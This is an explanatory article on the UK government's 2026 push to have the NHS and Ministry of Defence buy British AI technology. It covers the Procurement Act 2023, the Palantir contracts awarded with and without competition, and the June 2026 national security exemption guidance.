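# The UK push for the NHS and Ministry of Defence to buy British AI technology (2026)

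## What ministers proposed in March 2026, and how the British state buys

Public procurement is the state's buying of goods and services from outside suppliers. In the United Kingdom it comes to more than £400 billion a year, according to the Institute for Government (2025), a London think tank. In 2026 the government set out to steer more of that money toward British technology companies, especially those working in artificial intelligence (AI), starting with the budgets of the National Health Service (NHS) and the Ministry of Defence. Ministers did this without a new law, relying on exemptions that were in the Procurement Act 2023 from the start. The Act governs most public buying in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and came into force on 24 February 2025.

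### The interview and the Mais lecture

Spencer Livermore, then a Treasury minister who worked closely with the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, described the plan to the Guardian in mid-March 2026. In Eastern Eye's account of the interview, *UK government pushes NHS and defence to buy British AI tech*, he argued that the state had long been slow to adopt new technology and was rarely a young company's first customer. The government would therefore set up a "rapid innovation procurement taskforce" to work outside the traditional buying process. Livermore said defence and health would pilot it to "get the state to buy new technologies quicker".

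The plan combined two different aims, buying faster and buying British. An NHS trust that can sign a contract in weeks can sign it with a Californian company as easily as with one from Leeds. To favour the Leeds company, the trust needs further permission, which trade agreements restrict. Livermore's remarks about the taskforce dealt with speed, but much of the political pressure concerned nationality, because Labour was being criticised for its ties to large American technology companies such as Palantir, a data-analysis firm that holds NHS contracts.

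Reeves spoke directly about suppliers' nationality in the Mais lecture, a yearly address on economic policy at Bayes Business School in London. She gave it on 17 March, although Eastern Eye dates it to 1 July. Reeves (2026), in *Mais Lecture 2026*, spent only a few sentences of a long speech on procurement. She wanted it to become "a launchpad for scale-ups — not a cheque for global incumbents", a scale-up being a young company that is growing fast. The government would "not be agnostic about where things are made". It would stand behind "British business and British bidders" and publish guidance on how buyers in critical sectors, including AI, should apply national security exemptions. The only purchase she put a figure on was in a related field, where the government would spend up to £1 billion on quantum computers from the first UK companies to make them at commercial scale.

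She also denied that "securonomics", her name for a strategy in which an active state chooses which industries to protect or grow, was protectionism. She was talking about the strategy as a whole, not the procurement plans in particular. "This is not a protectionist agenda," she said, nor a defence of incumbents against competition. In AI, Britain could not "own the whole stack" and would not build a "sovereign wall" to shelter behind. Her denial is partly fair, since she proposed no tariff on foreign technology and no ban on foreign bidders. But standing behind British bidders still means treating bidders differently by nationality, and an American or German company that loses a contract for that reason will see little difference between this and protectionism.

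Ministers argue more narrowly that national security justifies the choice and the law already allows it. Chris Ward, the Cabinet Office minister then in charge of procurement, made this argument to MPs on 22 April. He said the government had to do more for British industry "within international law and international regulations", according to the parliamentary transcript in Westminster Brief's *Government procurement strategy*.

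The March promise was new only in officially encouraging the use of exemptions that already existed. In her Budget speech of November 2025, the technology news site DIGIT reported, Reeves had already told MPs that the government had changed procurement so that it could "buy British" where national security required it, and that this now included AI. Four months later she promised guidance on the same subject, and it came out in June. In *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, delivered on 14 July, Reeves (2026) again took credit for changing the rules. Ward was more exact in April, saying that the government had "not jumped to legislation" and was working with existing exemptions.

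### The missing taskforce and the change of government

Livermore's taskforce does not appear in the government's main statements on the policy in the five months after his interview. In the Mais lecture, Reeves said only that the government was "exploring new ways to procure innovative solutions" in areas like defence and health, the same two sectors, and did not mention a body to run a pilot. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Reeves (2026) listed AI measures including a £500 million Sovereign AI unit to back British AI companies, a summit on AI adoption and an AI Economics Institute, but no procurement taskforce. On 26 March Ward, in *Modernising public procurement*, announced a package of reforms that named steel, shipbuilding, energy infrastructure and AI as the industries to protect. It did not include a taskforce either. Reeves also did not mention the taskforce at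 the Mansion House.

Three other bodies have names similar enough to cause confusion. Before Livermore spoke, the November 2025 Budget had promised a task-and-finish group, a temporary working party, on the barriers to buying innovation. The CBI, the employers' organisation, welcomed the promise at the time. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) followed in June 2026, to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly. Its purpose overlaps with the defence half of Livermore's pilot, but that does not prove it is the body he had in mind, and it does not cover the NHS. In July the prime minister's office gained an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former science minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it puts AI "at the very centre of government", a much wider brief than buying.

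So either the promised taskforce never started, or it started under another name and ministers did not say so. By late July it had also lost its sponsors. Andy Burnham's Labour government replaced Keir Starmer's that month. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list of 20 July, names John Healey as chancellor, Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office, Wes Streeting at defence and Yvette Cooper at health. It includes Livermore, Reeves and Ward among those who left.

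According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham also broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had held most of the government's AI work. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* explained that the science and innovation portfolio went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both departments and attends cabinet. The Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake, because three departments with wider briefs than DSIT's would find it harder to coordinate. This is a particular risk for this policy, which already needed the Treasury, the Cabinet Office,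 the health department and the Ministry of Defence to work together.

The policy survived the change of administration. Burnham spoke on 21 July of "using public procurement to back British industry". Haigh (2026) quoted him in a letter to two parliamentary committee chairs on 6 August, in which she credited the previous administration with two steps on national security: a Treasury letter to accounting officers (the officials who answer to Parliament for each department's spending) and the new Cabinet Office guidance. She did not mention a taskforce, but wrote that the government now had to go "further and faster" and that she would revise the National Procurement Policy Statement, which sets the government's priorities for public buyers. The emphasis had also shifted to local jobs, skills and work experience for young people, which take up most of the letter. AI comes up once, in the list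 of what her predecessors had done.

Technology stayed closer to the centre of Healey's version. On 31 August he opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme that buys research from British AI start-ups. Two were for the health department and the Ministry of Defence, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). This at least resembled Livermore's promise that the state would be an early customer in those two sectors, though it used a funding scheme rather than a taskforce. HM Treasury also kept on Reeves's entrepreneurship adviser, Alex Depledge, whose work included procurement reform, until November. At the start of December, Streeting was promising to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of arms buying with a faster one, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks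 private finance* (2026).

### How a public body buys

Many public bodies share the £400 billion of spending. Haigh put central government's share at about £90 billion a year. Andrew Forzani, a senior procurement official, told a UK parliamentary committee that defence accounts for £31 billion or £32 billion. NHS trusts, councils, schools, police forces and other bodies that do their own buying spend the rest. A minister can instruct a department, but mostly has to rely on general rules and the National Procurement Policy Statement to influence a council or hospital. Buyers under the Act must take the statement into account. Ward (2025) told an MP in *Government Departments* that the current version took effect alongside the Act.

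The Act requires buyers to take account of the importance of value for money, maximising public benefit, being open about their decisions, and acting with integrity. They must treat suppliers alike unless a real difference between them justifies different treatment. They must also consider whether they can remove or reduce the particular barriers that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, usually firms with fewer than 250 staff) may face. They do not have to award SMEs any contracts.

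The Act's full rules apply to "covered procurement", which means contracts that are above a value threshold and not exempt. For most goods and services in 2026, the threshold is roughly £135,000 for central government and £208,000 for local bodies, including VAT. For building works it is a little over £5 million. Smaller purchases follow lighter rules, and central departments may reserve many of them for suppliers in the UK or in one part of it.

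Suppose an NHS trust wants software that drafts discharge letters and expects to pay £600,000 over three years, which is well above the threshold. In an ordinary competition, the trust publishes a notice setting out what it needs, the conditions bidders must meet to take part, and the criteria for judging bids. It can run a single round open to any supplier or design a procedure with several stages, such as a shortlist followed by demonstrations. Using the published criteria, the trust awards the contract to the "most advantageous" tender, which need not be the cheapest. Losing bidders get an assessment of their bids and normally have a short period before the contract is signed in which to challenge the result.

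The trust might well avoid most of this by using a framework, a standing agreement with suppliers that have already competed for a place on it. The trust then invites some of them to a smaller competition or, in some cases, orders directly from one. Frameworks save buyers a lot of time, but they can shut out new companies with good products, because an ordinary framework commonly runs for up to four years and admits no new suppliers in that time. The Act also allows open frameworks, which must admit new suppliers at intervals, but buyers do not have to use them.

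A direct award is covered procurement without a competition. The Act permits it on listed grounds, such as when only one company can supply the product because it owns the intellectual property, when an emergency leaves no time for a competition, or when the buyer wants a prototype to test. The buyer must normally publish a notice first to explain the choice.

An exempted contract is outside the rules on covered procurement. Schedule 2 to the Act lists the types, and two matter most to the government's plans: contracts for research and development services, and contracts that a buyer considers should be exempt from all or part of the Act in the interests of national security. Ministers have not always distinguished exemption from direct award. Ward (2026), in *Government Procurement in the National Interest*, described the June guidance as telling departments to use national security powers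 "to direct award" contracts to British companies, whereas *Government procurement to prioritise national security* had announced guidance on an exemption. The result may be the same for a company that wanted the work, but a court may treat the two routes differently because the buyer has to satisfy different conditions for each.

In covered procurement, a buyer also may not discriminate against a treaty state supplier, meaning a company entitled to equal treatment under one of Britain's trade agreements. The widest of these is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. Where the agreement covers the purchase, the trust with the discharge letters therefore cannot award extra marks for being British or reject an American bidder for being American. It can ask for things that British companies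 may happen to do well, such as experience with NHS records, as long as the contract really requires them. A minister who wants to go further has to find an exemption.

### Why small companies struggle to get in

None of these rules mentions company size as a reason to reject a bidder. Small companies lose out earlier, usually at the conditions for taking part. A buyer that will depend on a supplier for three years wants to know that the supplier will survive that long, so it asks for a minimum annual turnover or cash in the bank. Suppose a start-up with annual sales of £300,000 bids for a contract worth £200,000 a year. If the buyer requires turnover of twice the yearly contract value, the start-up needs £400,000 and is rejected before anyone has looked at its software. The test measures how long the company has been selling and gives little indication of whether its product works.

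The demand for a track record is worse, because a company needs a public customer in order to win one. HM Treasury's *Entrepreneurship in the UK* (2025) describes a similar "catch-22" among companies built on new science, which need investment to grow but cannot prove their commercial potential to investors until they have grown. An early contract solves this problem, and the Treasury reported that entrepreneurs repeatedly say they need revenue more than investment. In April, the chair of the Commons science committee told Ward that witnesses had often told the committee a government contract was worth more to a start-up than a grant.

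The cost of bidding also weighs more heavily on small suppliers. Ward told his July audience about a domestic violence charity in his Brighton constituency that had spent £30,000 and several months on one bid. This is a single anecdote about a charity, but the same calculation applies to technology companies. A £30,000 bid is 0.3 per cent of the price of a £10 million contract and 15 per cent of a £200,000 one. A company that wins one bid in five would spend £150,000 on bids for each £200,000 contract it won. A large supplier with a bid department and a library of old answers can afford that, but most companies of eight people cannot, and the people who write their bids are likely to be the same people who build the product.

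The law already limits what buyers can demand, which makes the problem harder to fix through legislation. Under the Act, conditions of participation must be a proportionate way of checking that a supplier can do the job. A buyer may not insist on audited accounts from a company that has no legal duty to have them, demand insurance before awarding the contract, or require previous work for a particular public body. The then digital minister, Jones (2025), told Baroness Lane-Fox that the Act was meant to create a simpler system that new suppliers could enter more easily. In the April exchange in Westminster Brief, however, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson said many small businesses reported that it had made things worse. Ward replied that he "basically" agreed with her about the system, though he thought the Act had made some progress. Another MP quoted the British Chambers of Commerce as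 saying that the share of spending that reaches SMEs was "stuck in a rut" at 20 per cent. The Act had been in force for only fourteen months, which is early to judge its results.

*Innovation Procurement Competency Centres* (Shiraji, 2026) puts more of the blame on buyers. It says they have too few staff who know how to buy new things, that purchases must pass risk and compliance checks before they can go ahead, and that problems with putting a product to use are found too late. The paper is arguing for specialist centres to help public bodies buy innovation, but its diagnosis fits the gap between a fairly permissive Act and cautious practice. When a supplier fails, an official can defend the choice more easily if it was a large incumbent that passed the turnover test than if it was a start-up.

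The government's measures so far mostly aim to reduce paperwork. Ward's March package included a "tell us once" principle, under which a company would enter its details once rather than for every bid. In April he promised a rapid review to remove accumulated requirements, which he compared to a Christmas tree. The *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) action plan* had scheduled a handbook on buying innovation for March 2026 and simplified templates for April. Sovereign AI is the one clear case of a public buyer dropping the financial tests. Its *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* lists no minimum turnover, net assets or cash reserves for its research scheme, and offers upfront payment where a small company could not otherwise afford to take part.

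Other reforms work in the opposite direction. Social value is the part of a bid's score that rewards wider benefits, such as apprenticeships or local jobs. Ward himself had called it a tick-box exercise and a barrier to small firms when it counted for 10 per cent of the score. Under the model that Haigh described in August, it will count for 20 per cent in central government contracts above £5 million from January 2027, and for 10 per cent in those between £1 million and £5 million. These weightings will not affect a start-up selling a £200,000 pilot. But if the pilot succeeds and the department wants to use the software everywhere, the start-up will have to compete on work placements against suppliers with thousands of staff.

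## Palantir and the AI contracts awarded without competition

By October 2026 the British government had spent or agreed to spend at least £992 million with Palantir, according to *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026). Most of the argument about the company concerns two contracts, one awarded by NHS England after a competition and the other by the Ministry of Defence without one. Both bodies are now due to stay with Palantir until March 2029.

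### The NHS contract

The Federated Data Platform is software that lets NHS staff see information from separate computer systems in one place. For example, hospital staff planning an operation may otherwise have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free theatre. The platform does not replace patients' records. Powell (2026) explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust and each integrated care board (the body that plans and pays for an area's health services) has its own version. NHS England runs another for national planning. The platform's core is Foundry, a product Palantir already sold.

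NHS England bought the Federated Data Platform through competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with bidders before they make final offers. It received seven tenders and signed with Palantir on 22 November 2023. Oracle and IBM were among the losing bidders, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) covered the purchase, so NHS England could not have favoured a British bidder.

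Reports put the contract's value anywhere from £182 million to nearly £500 million. The official award notice, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), lists a value of £182,242,760 before VAT. Because the NHS pays for the services as it uses them, this could rise to a forecast £330 million, the figure in most headlines, if the contract runs for its full seven years. NHS England did not commit to spending either amount.

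NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists only three of those years as committed, from March 2024 to March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. Ben Coleman, a Labour MP, argued in June 2026 that politicians were wrong to call the 2027 date a break clause, because the contract would end then unless ministers extended it. Preet Kaur Gill, then the health innovation minister, agreed, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Officials still had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if the contract was not being extended, so December 2026 was the last month to decide.

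Palantir was already running an NHS data platform when it made the bid that won in November 2023. It had started during the pandemic, and at the end of 2022 NHS England extended the arrangement by six months for £12 million. NHS England's *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023) justified the extension on the grounds that replacing Palantir then would have meant running two procurements for the same service at once, which was "both impractical and uneconomic". A contract notice from NHS England (2023) records that Palantir got another £24.9 million in June 2023 for a year's help in moving from Foundry to the platform of whichever company won the competition.

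Cori Crider of Foxglove, which campaigns and brings legal cases over technology, had called the competition "a stitch-up". She said Palantir had by then received more than £60 million without a competitive tender, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £25 million contract to Palantir to transition to FDP*. She also said the coming contract was worth £480 million, which may be the source of the "approaching £500 million" that the MP Martin Wrigley cited in an April debate (Hansard, 2026). The seven tenders are some evidence against a stitch-up, but the other six bidders were competing with a company that had learned how the NHS works during the pandemic, while the NHS was paying it.

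### The Ministry of Defence contract

The defence contract covers licences and support for software that the armed forces use in planning and live operations. An earlier agreement worth up to £75.2 million ran for three years from December 2022, according to Tussell's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd UK MOD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). Its successor runs from April 2026 to March 2029 and is worth £240.6 million, more than three times as much for the same length of time. The ministry's notices list no break point.

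The Ministry of Defence made a direct award, which is still governed by the Act. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* wrongly attributed the lack of competition to a defence and security exemption.

Section 41 of the Act permits direct awards on the grounds listed in Schedule 5. UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence minister, told Wrigley the ministry had relied on two of them, paragraphs 6 and 7. Paragraph 6 applies where, for technical reasons, only one supplier can provide what the buyer needs and there is no reasonable alternative. Paragraph 7 applies where two conditions are both met: the new contract extends or partly replaces what an existing supplier already provides, and another supplier's product would be so different from the old one, or so incompatible with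 it, that running or maintaining it would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties".

The Ministry of Defence gave its reasons in *UK5* (2025), the notice that announced the award. It said that only Palantir could license the architecture on which the ministry's data analysis runs, and that no other company knew the architecture well enough to support it fully. It also said that a new supplier would have to rebuild the architecture, get it through security accreditation again and retrain staff, which would disrupt military planning and reduce the ministry's ability to work with NATO allies' systems.

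All of that may be true, but much of it follows from having bought Palantir's software before. As Pollard set them out, neither ground depends on whether the buyer could have avoided relying so heavily on one company. A start-up selling to the ministry for the first time cannot use paragraph 7, because the ministry has no earlier product from that company for the new one to match.

### What the buyer has to publish

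Before an ordinary direct award, the buyer publishes a transparency notice that names the supplier and the legal ground for the award. It then publishes a contract award notice, which normally starts the standstill, a short period for challenges before anyone signs. After signing, the buyer publishes a contract details notice and, for large contracts, a copy of the contract.

The Ministry of Defence published the transparency notice at 1:39 pm on 17 December 2025 and the award notice 14 minutes later, according to its procurement record, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025). It then set a standstill of eight working days, which ran over Christmas, and signed on 30 December, the day the standstill ended. A competitor that wanted to object therefore had until then to instruct lawyers.

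The details notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), was published on 23 January. It gave a different justification, that this was a new defence contract rather than a change to an old one, but also referred readers back to December's explanation. Officials added that a redacted copy of the contract would be available "upon request", but the law requires departments to put the contract online within 90 days or state publicly that they are withholding it on national security or commercial grounds, according to Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*. The ministry had done neither, and blamed an "admin error". Without the contract, outsiders cannot check whether the ministry could leave before 2029 or what leaving would cost.

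### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

Buyers call this problem lock-in. The cost of changing supplier grows until staying looks like the only sensible choice. A direct award on grounds of compatibility can make lock-in worse. Over the award's three years, staff build more tools on the supplier's software, and more of them learn to use nothing else. When the contract next comes up, leaving is technically harder and the legal case for another direct award is stronger.

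NHS England says it planned for this. It owns any products it commissions and the canonical data model, a set of common definitions that ensures "admission" means the same thing from one hospital to another. It can also export its data at any time. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box and may use the bank's tools. A trust that moved to another bank could take its belongings but would leave behind some of the tools it had used to build them. He told the Health and Social Care Committee that the trusts most at risk were those that previously had very little of their own, which are also the ones that gain most from the platform.

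Gill replied that the NHS was not locked in and pointed out that the government had already stopped using another Palantir system, the one for its Homes for Ukraine scheme. The example is fair, but a system for matching refugees with hosts is much easier to replace than software that 139 hospital trusts use every day. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, was less reassuring, saying that changing supplier could take between one and three years and that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while a replacement caught up.

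### Vallance's promise and the case against Palantir

In March 2026 Patrick Vallance, then science minister, told MPs that future deals would involve "a very different way of doing contracts" and include British companies, according to The Daily Perspective's *UK Government Eyes Early Exit From Palantir Contract as Procurement Overhaul Begins* (2026), an AI-generated news article. Wrigley answered that the government must use the break points in the Palantir contracts to move to British suppliers, or it would go on doing the same thing. Vallance replied that the government was already "doing something very different".

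By then the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had told its members to limit their use of the NHS platform. Some critics object to the company itself, which had early backing from the CIA and works for the American immigration enforcement agency. Campaigners also fear that a future government could open the platform to the Home Office and the police. NHS England replies that Palantir may process data only on NHS instructions, may not use it to train AI models, and must keep it in Britain. These terms limit Palantir, but a later government could change the NHS's instructions.

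Mistrust of Palantir does practical harm whether or not the fears are justified. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that about 60,000 more people had opted out of sharing their NHS data in four months, which James Frith, Gill's successor, attributed to distrust of the company. Opt-outs leave gaps that make the data less useful for planning and research, whoever supplies the software.

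MPs worried more about dependence on Palantir. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called the company's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee wanted the government to leave the NHS contract in 2027 and either build a replacement itself or find a British one. In July the health committee also urged ministers to find an alternative by the spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

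Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, said that leaving the contract early would "harm patient care" (Digital Health, *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract*, 2026). The extent of any harm depends on how much good the platform does, which nobody has measured properly. Gill credited it with helping 100,000 patients to have procedures. In August, Koopman (2026) reported NHS figures in which one of the platform's hospital tools cut delays by up to 28 per cent, contrary to earlier findings of no improvement (*NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to*). Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that such figures cannot show what would have happened without the platform. Hennessy gave the example of a trust that quickly shortens its waiting list by removing people who have died or already had treatment, although the remaining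 patients may be seen no sooner. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform independently, but its final report is not due until 2029.

Gill said that officials had looked for a British supplier before the 2023 competition and that companies with the capability "simply did not exist". Hennessy partly disagreed. He said Greater Manchester's care board already has a system that can match Palantir's for its own purposes and that includes GP records, which the national platform lacks. He thought it would be easy to assemble the same functions from British parts, though not necessarily from one company. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute saw no lack of British talent but called a fully sovereign replacement "a stretch" in the time available. So the obstacle is partly how the NHS buys. A single contract for the whole system favours a company that can supply all of it, and smaller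 British suppliers would need time to form a consortium.

### The decision of November 2026

On 16 November Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's contract by two years and then end it. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported that a new competition would open in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Palantir welcomed the decision and promised to invest more in Britain.

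Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) also celebrated it as the start of a search for British companies to replace Palantir. Frith promised less than that. The government wants more room for British technology, but foreign companies will be able to bid, and he did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) reported that ministers had accepted a review's conclusion that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive. Foxglove replied that nobody needed to do it in four months. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) pointed out that the contract obliges Palantir to keep the service going for up to 24 months after it ends. Counted from March 2027, that would also have lasted until March 2029. The choice was therefore between two years of winding down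 and two years of carrying on as before, in which more trusts can join and build on Foundry. Thompson's warning about stopping development is the best argument for carrying on, but doing so will leave the next supplier with more to replace.

The new timetable is tight as well. If the competition opens in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will choose a winner in January 2029, two months before Palantir's contract ends. If it opens in October, the contract will end before the NHS has chosen. Thompson told MPs that the NHS can plan a move in detail only once it knows who has won, so Palantir may well still be working for the NHS after March 2029 even if it loses.

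### More than 280 deals without competition

Palantir's defence contract was unusual mainly in its size. In *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (10 November 2026), the campaigning legal group Good Law Project counted more than 280 AI deals, worth over £500 million in total, that public bodies had signed without any competitive process since Labour took office in July 2024. Another 42 had involved only limited competition. Most were signed under Starmer, and several after Burnham took over.

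The figures come from Sell to State, a company that collects procurement data. It searched contract descriptions for words such as "AI" and "LLM" (large language model) and for product names such as ChatGPT. It left out orders under long-term agreements with approved suppliers, which is why Good Law Project calls the total conservative. The search also missed contracts that do not use these words. Palantir's £240.6 million defence deal is not in the data and would have raised the total by almost half. But the largest contract the search found pays KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI. The £500 million total is a rough guide to how often buyers skip competition, but it is a poor measure of how much the state spends on AI.

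The law did not require buyers to put about 60 per cent of the contracts out to tender. Good Law Project objects that the thresholds are so high that contracts worth millions can be awarded without competition, but the £5.2 million threshold it cites is for defence building works. Software falls under the much lower limits for goods and services. If 60 per cent of the 280 contracts were each worth £208,000, the usual limit for local bodies, they would total about £35 million. Some contracts, including some in defence, have higher limits, but most of the money must be in the remaining hundred or so contracts, for which buyers did need a legal reason to avoid a competition. More than a third of all the contracts were direct awards or had no published call for competition.

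The Cabinet Office did not explain to Good Law Project why buyers were signing so many AI contracts this way. Many of the suppliers were American, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Who gains when buyers skip competition

The Ministry of Defence gave Adarga, the kind of British start-up that ministers say they want to help, a £12 million contract for a military AI platform without a competition. A company that size might not have survived a long tender against larger rivals. But Palantir's contract with the same ministry, also awarded without a competition, is worth twenty times as much.

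The imbalance has a lot to do with when the rules start to apply to each company. A buyer can choose a start-up's £100,000 pilot without special permission because the contract is below the threshold. If the pilot works and the department wants the product everywhere, the price rises above the threshold, and the buyer must hold a competition or rely on one of the grounds in Schedule 5. The ground for prototypes covers testing, which is over by then. Paragraph 7 could in principle help the start-up, since its product is now in use. But the company with the most software already installed has the strongest claim, because a pilot in one office is much easier to replace than a system that a whole ministry depends on.

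Palantir was leading a private review of how the ministry buys software while the ministry was awarding it the £240.6 million contract, according to *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026). Mosley presented the results to Pollard in February. He recommended less paperwork, which almost any start-up would ask for, and lighter scrutiny of new deals. He also recommended that the ministry expand existing contracts without fresh competition, which helps only companies that already have one. The ministry rejected one of the review's 35 recommendations outright.

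## The June 2026 guidance on the national security exemption

In April 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Ward whether his procurement reforms would prevent a repeat of the Palantir defence contract. She said the Ministry of Defence had chosen a large American AI company without a competition when British companies were "desperate for that kind of investment". Ward replied that part of his package aimed to help Britain's AI industry and its start-ups, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. For AI, the main result was guidance on the national security exemption, which the Cabinet Office published in June 2026. A department could still choose Palantir under this guidance, but for most large AI purchases it should now consult another part of government first, and it will probably need the Treasury's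 permission to reject that advice.

### From the March announcement to PPN 025

The Cabinet Office announced the guidance on 26 March in a press release, *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*. The release says the guidance would favour British business "where necessary to protect our national security", which is narrower than the headline, which readers could take for an order to buy British. Digital Watch's *National security rules to prioritise UK contracts in AI, steel and shipbuilding* repeated the condition, describing departments as "directed to prioritise British businesses where necessary to protect national security". "Directed" is a strong word for guidance that leaves each department to decide whether security requires a British supplier. The guidance gives departments no new grounds for preferring a British supplier without a security reason,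 however good the British product is.

Ward usually included a similar condition. In a written answer on 8 June, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Shipbuilding* (2026), he said departments would use the exemption "where lawful and appropriate". MPs often understood the policy more broadly. In the April debate they asked him to add pottery, bricks, food and textiles to the list of protected industries. Ward said he had begun with the four sectors where his existing powers let him act at once, and that he wanted to go further. He did not question whether the proposed industries were relevant to national security.

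On 19 June the government published a short procurement policy note, longer guidance on how to apply it, and a Treasury letter about spending. The Cabinet Office normally uses such notes to tell departments how to buy. *PPN 025* (2026) acknowledged that officials could be unsure when they could legitimately use the exemption, and asked them to support "a more interventionist, market-shaping approach". Market shaping means using the state's purchases to influence which suppliers will exist in a few years, as well as to meet today's needs.

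The guidance did not change the law. The exemption was already in paragraph 25 of Schedule 2 to the Procurement Act, and a policy note cannot amend an Act of Parliament. A headline in the law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Regulated procurement* (2026) said that the Cabinet Office had "redrawn" the exemption to cover four sectors, but two other law firms were more careful. DWF's *National security meets procurement* (2026) described the guidance as clarifying the exemption without expanding it, and Bevan Brittan's *National security exemptions* (2026) found no "extra layer of exemption" in it. The buyer still has to make the case for exempting each purchase in the four sectors.

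The rules for steel are stricter. In July Ward announced that every government contract using steel would require confirmation that the steel was British or an explanation of why it was not. A department that buys American AI does not have to explain that choice publicly.

### Which AI purchases the guidance covers

The guidance applies to what the Cabinet Office calls "relevant procurements", which it defines differently for each sector.

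| Sector | Purchases covered | Sector Lead named in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £5 million or more, in three categories | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Steel | £10 million or more, or over 500 tonnes of steel | Department for Business and Trade |
| Shipbuilding | Over £1 million | National Shipbuilding Office, in the Ministry of Defence |
| Energy infrastructure | No minimum value | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |

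Under the Cabinet Office's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), an AI purchase must be worth at least £5 million and belong to one of these categories:

- AI hardware, meaning the chips, data centres, networking, power and cooling that train and run AI systems.
- AI in critical national infrastructure, meaning AI built into essential services such as energy, water, transport, finance or health, where a failure could do serious harm.
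- AI involving "sensitive or personal information", such as health, financial or biometric records, where misuse could do harm.

A wider contract also counts if it contains an AI element that is worth £5 million by itself and fits one of the categories.

Osborne Clarke shortened the last category to "sensitive personal data", which is narrower than the original because it drops the word "or". The original can include ordinary personal information, and almost any AI system that deals with people's taxes, benefits or letters will handle some. It may also include classified military information, although the Cabinet Office's examples are all records about individuals. This matters for the Ministry of Defence because defence is not among the examples of essential services. AI for ships is covered separately by the shipbuilding category, which includes autonomy and AI at sea and starts at £1 million.

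Departments must estimate the value over the contract's whole life, including spending that they split into several orders or pay for by use. An AI service that costs £100,000 a month is covered if the contract lasts five years, because the total is £6 million. Orders through frameworks also count.

Even so, the £5 million threshold is about 37 times the value at which the Act's full rules begin for central government, and small companies seldom win contracts that large by themselves. A start-up's £200,000 pilot is far below the threshold, and so are the next few contracts the company might hope to win. The Act sets no minimum value for the exemption, so a department may still use it for a smaller purchase, but the guidance does not ask anyone to consider doing so.

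The Cabinet Office says it included AI because Britain needs enough control over critical computing infrastructure to be sure of continued access to it. That is a good reason to care who supplies a government data centre, but it applies less clearly to software that sorts benefit claims, where the main danger is misuse of the data.

### Who has to follow it, and who leads on AI

PPN 025 applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers). Councils, police forces and hospital trusts may choose to follow it, and the Cabinet Office encourages them to contact a Sector Lead about large or complex purchases. The Cabinet Office also asks private utilities to "strongly consider" applying the guidance when they buy energy infrastructure.

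The policy does not cover most public buying, because central government does less than a quarter of it. Ward told MPs in April that ministers could not use "mere guidance" to direct bodies beyond central government. He would need primary legislation, which he hoped to see in a later session of Parliament. When an MP complained that Transport for London bought Chinese buses, Ward said only that he was discussing it with the transport department. Haigh plans to reach these bodies through the revised National Procurement Policy Statement, which they only have to take into account.

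A Sector Lead is meant to know what departments plan to buy, what the market can supply and where the country depends on too few companies. The four were not equally prepared in June. The business department already had a published list of future steel purchases, and the industry had catalogued the types of steel made in Britain. The energy department had narrowed its focus to cables, transformers and control systems. For AI, the science department had a shared taxonomy of AI products and unspecified "initiatives" to shape the market. It listed chip design and photonics, which uses light to carry or process data, among Britain's strengths, and warned that a few global suppliers dominated advanced hardware.

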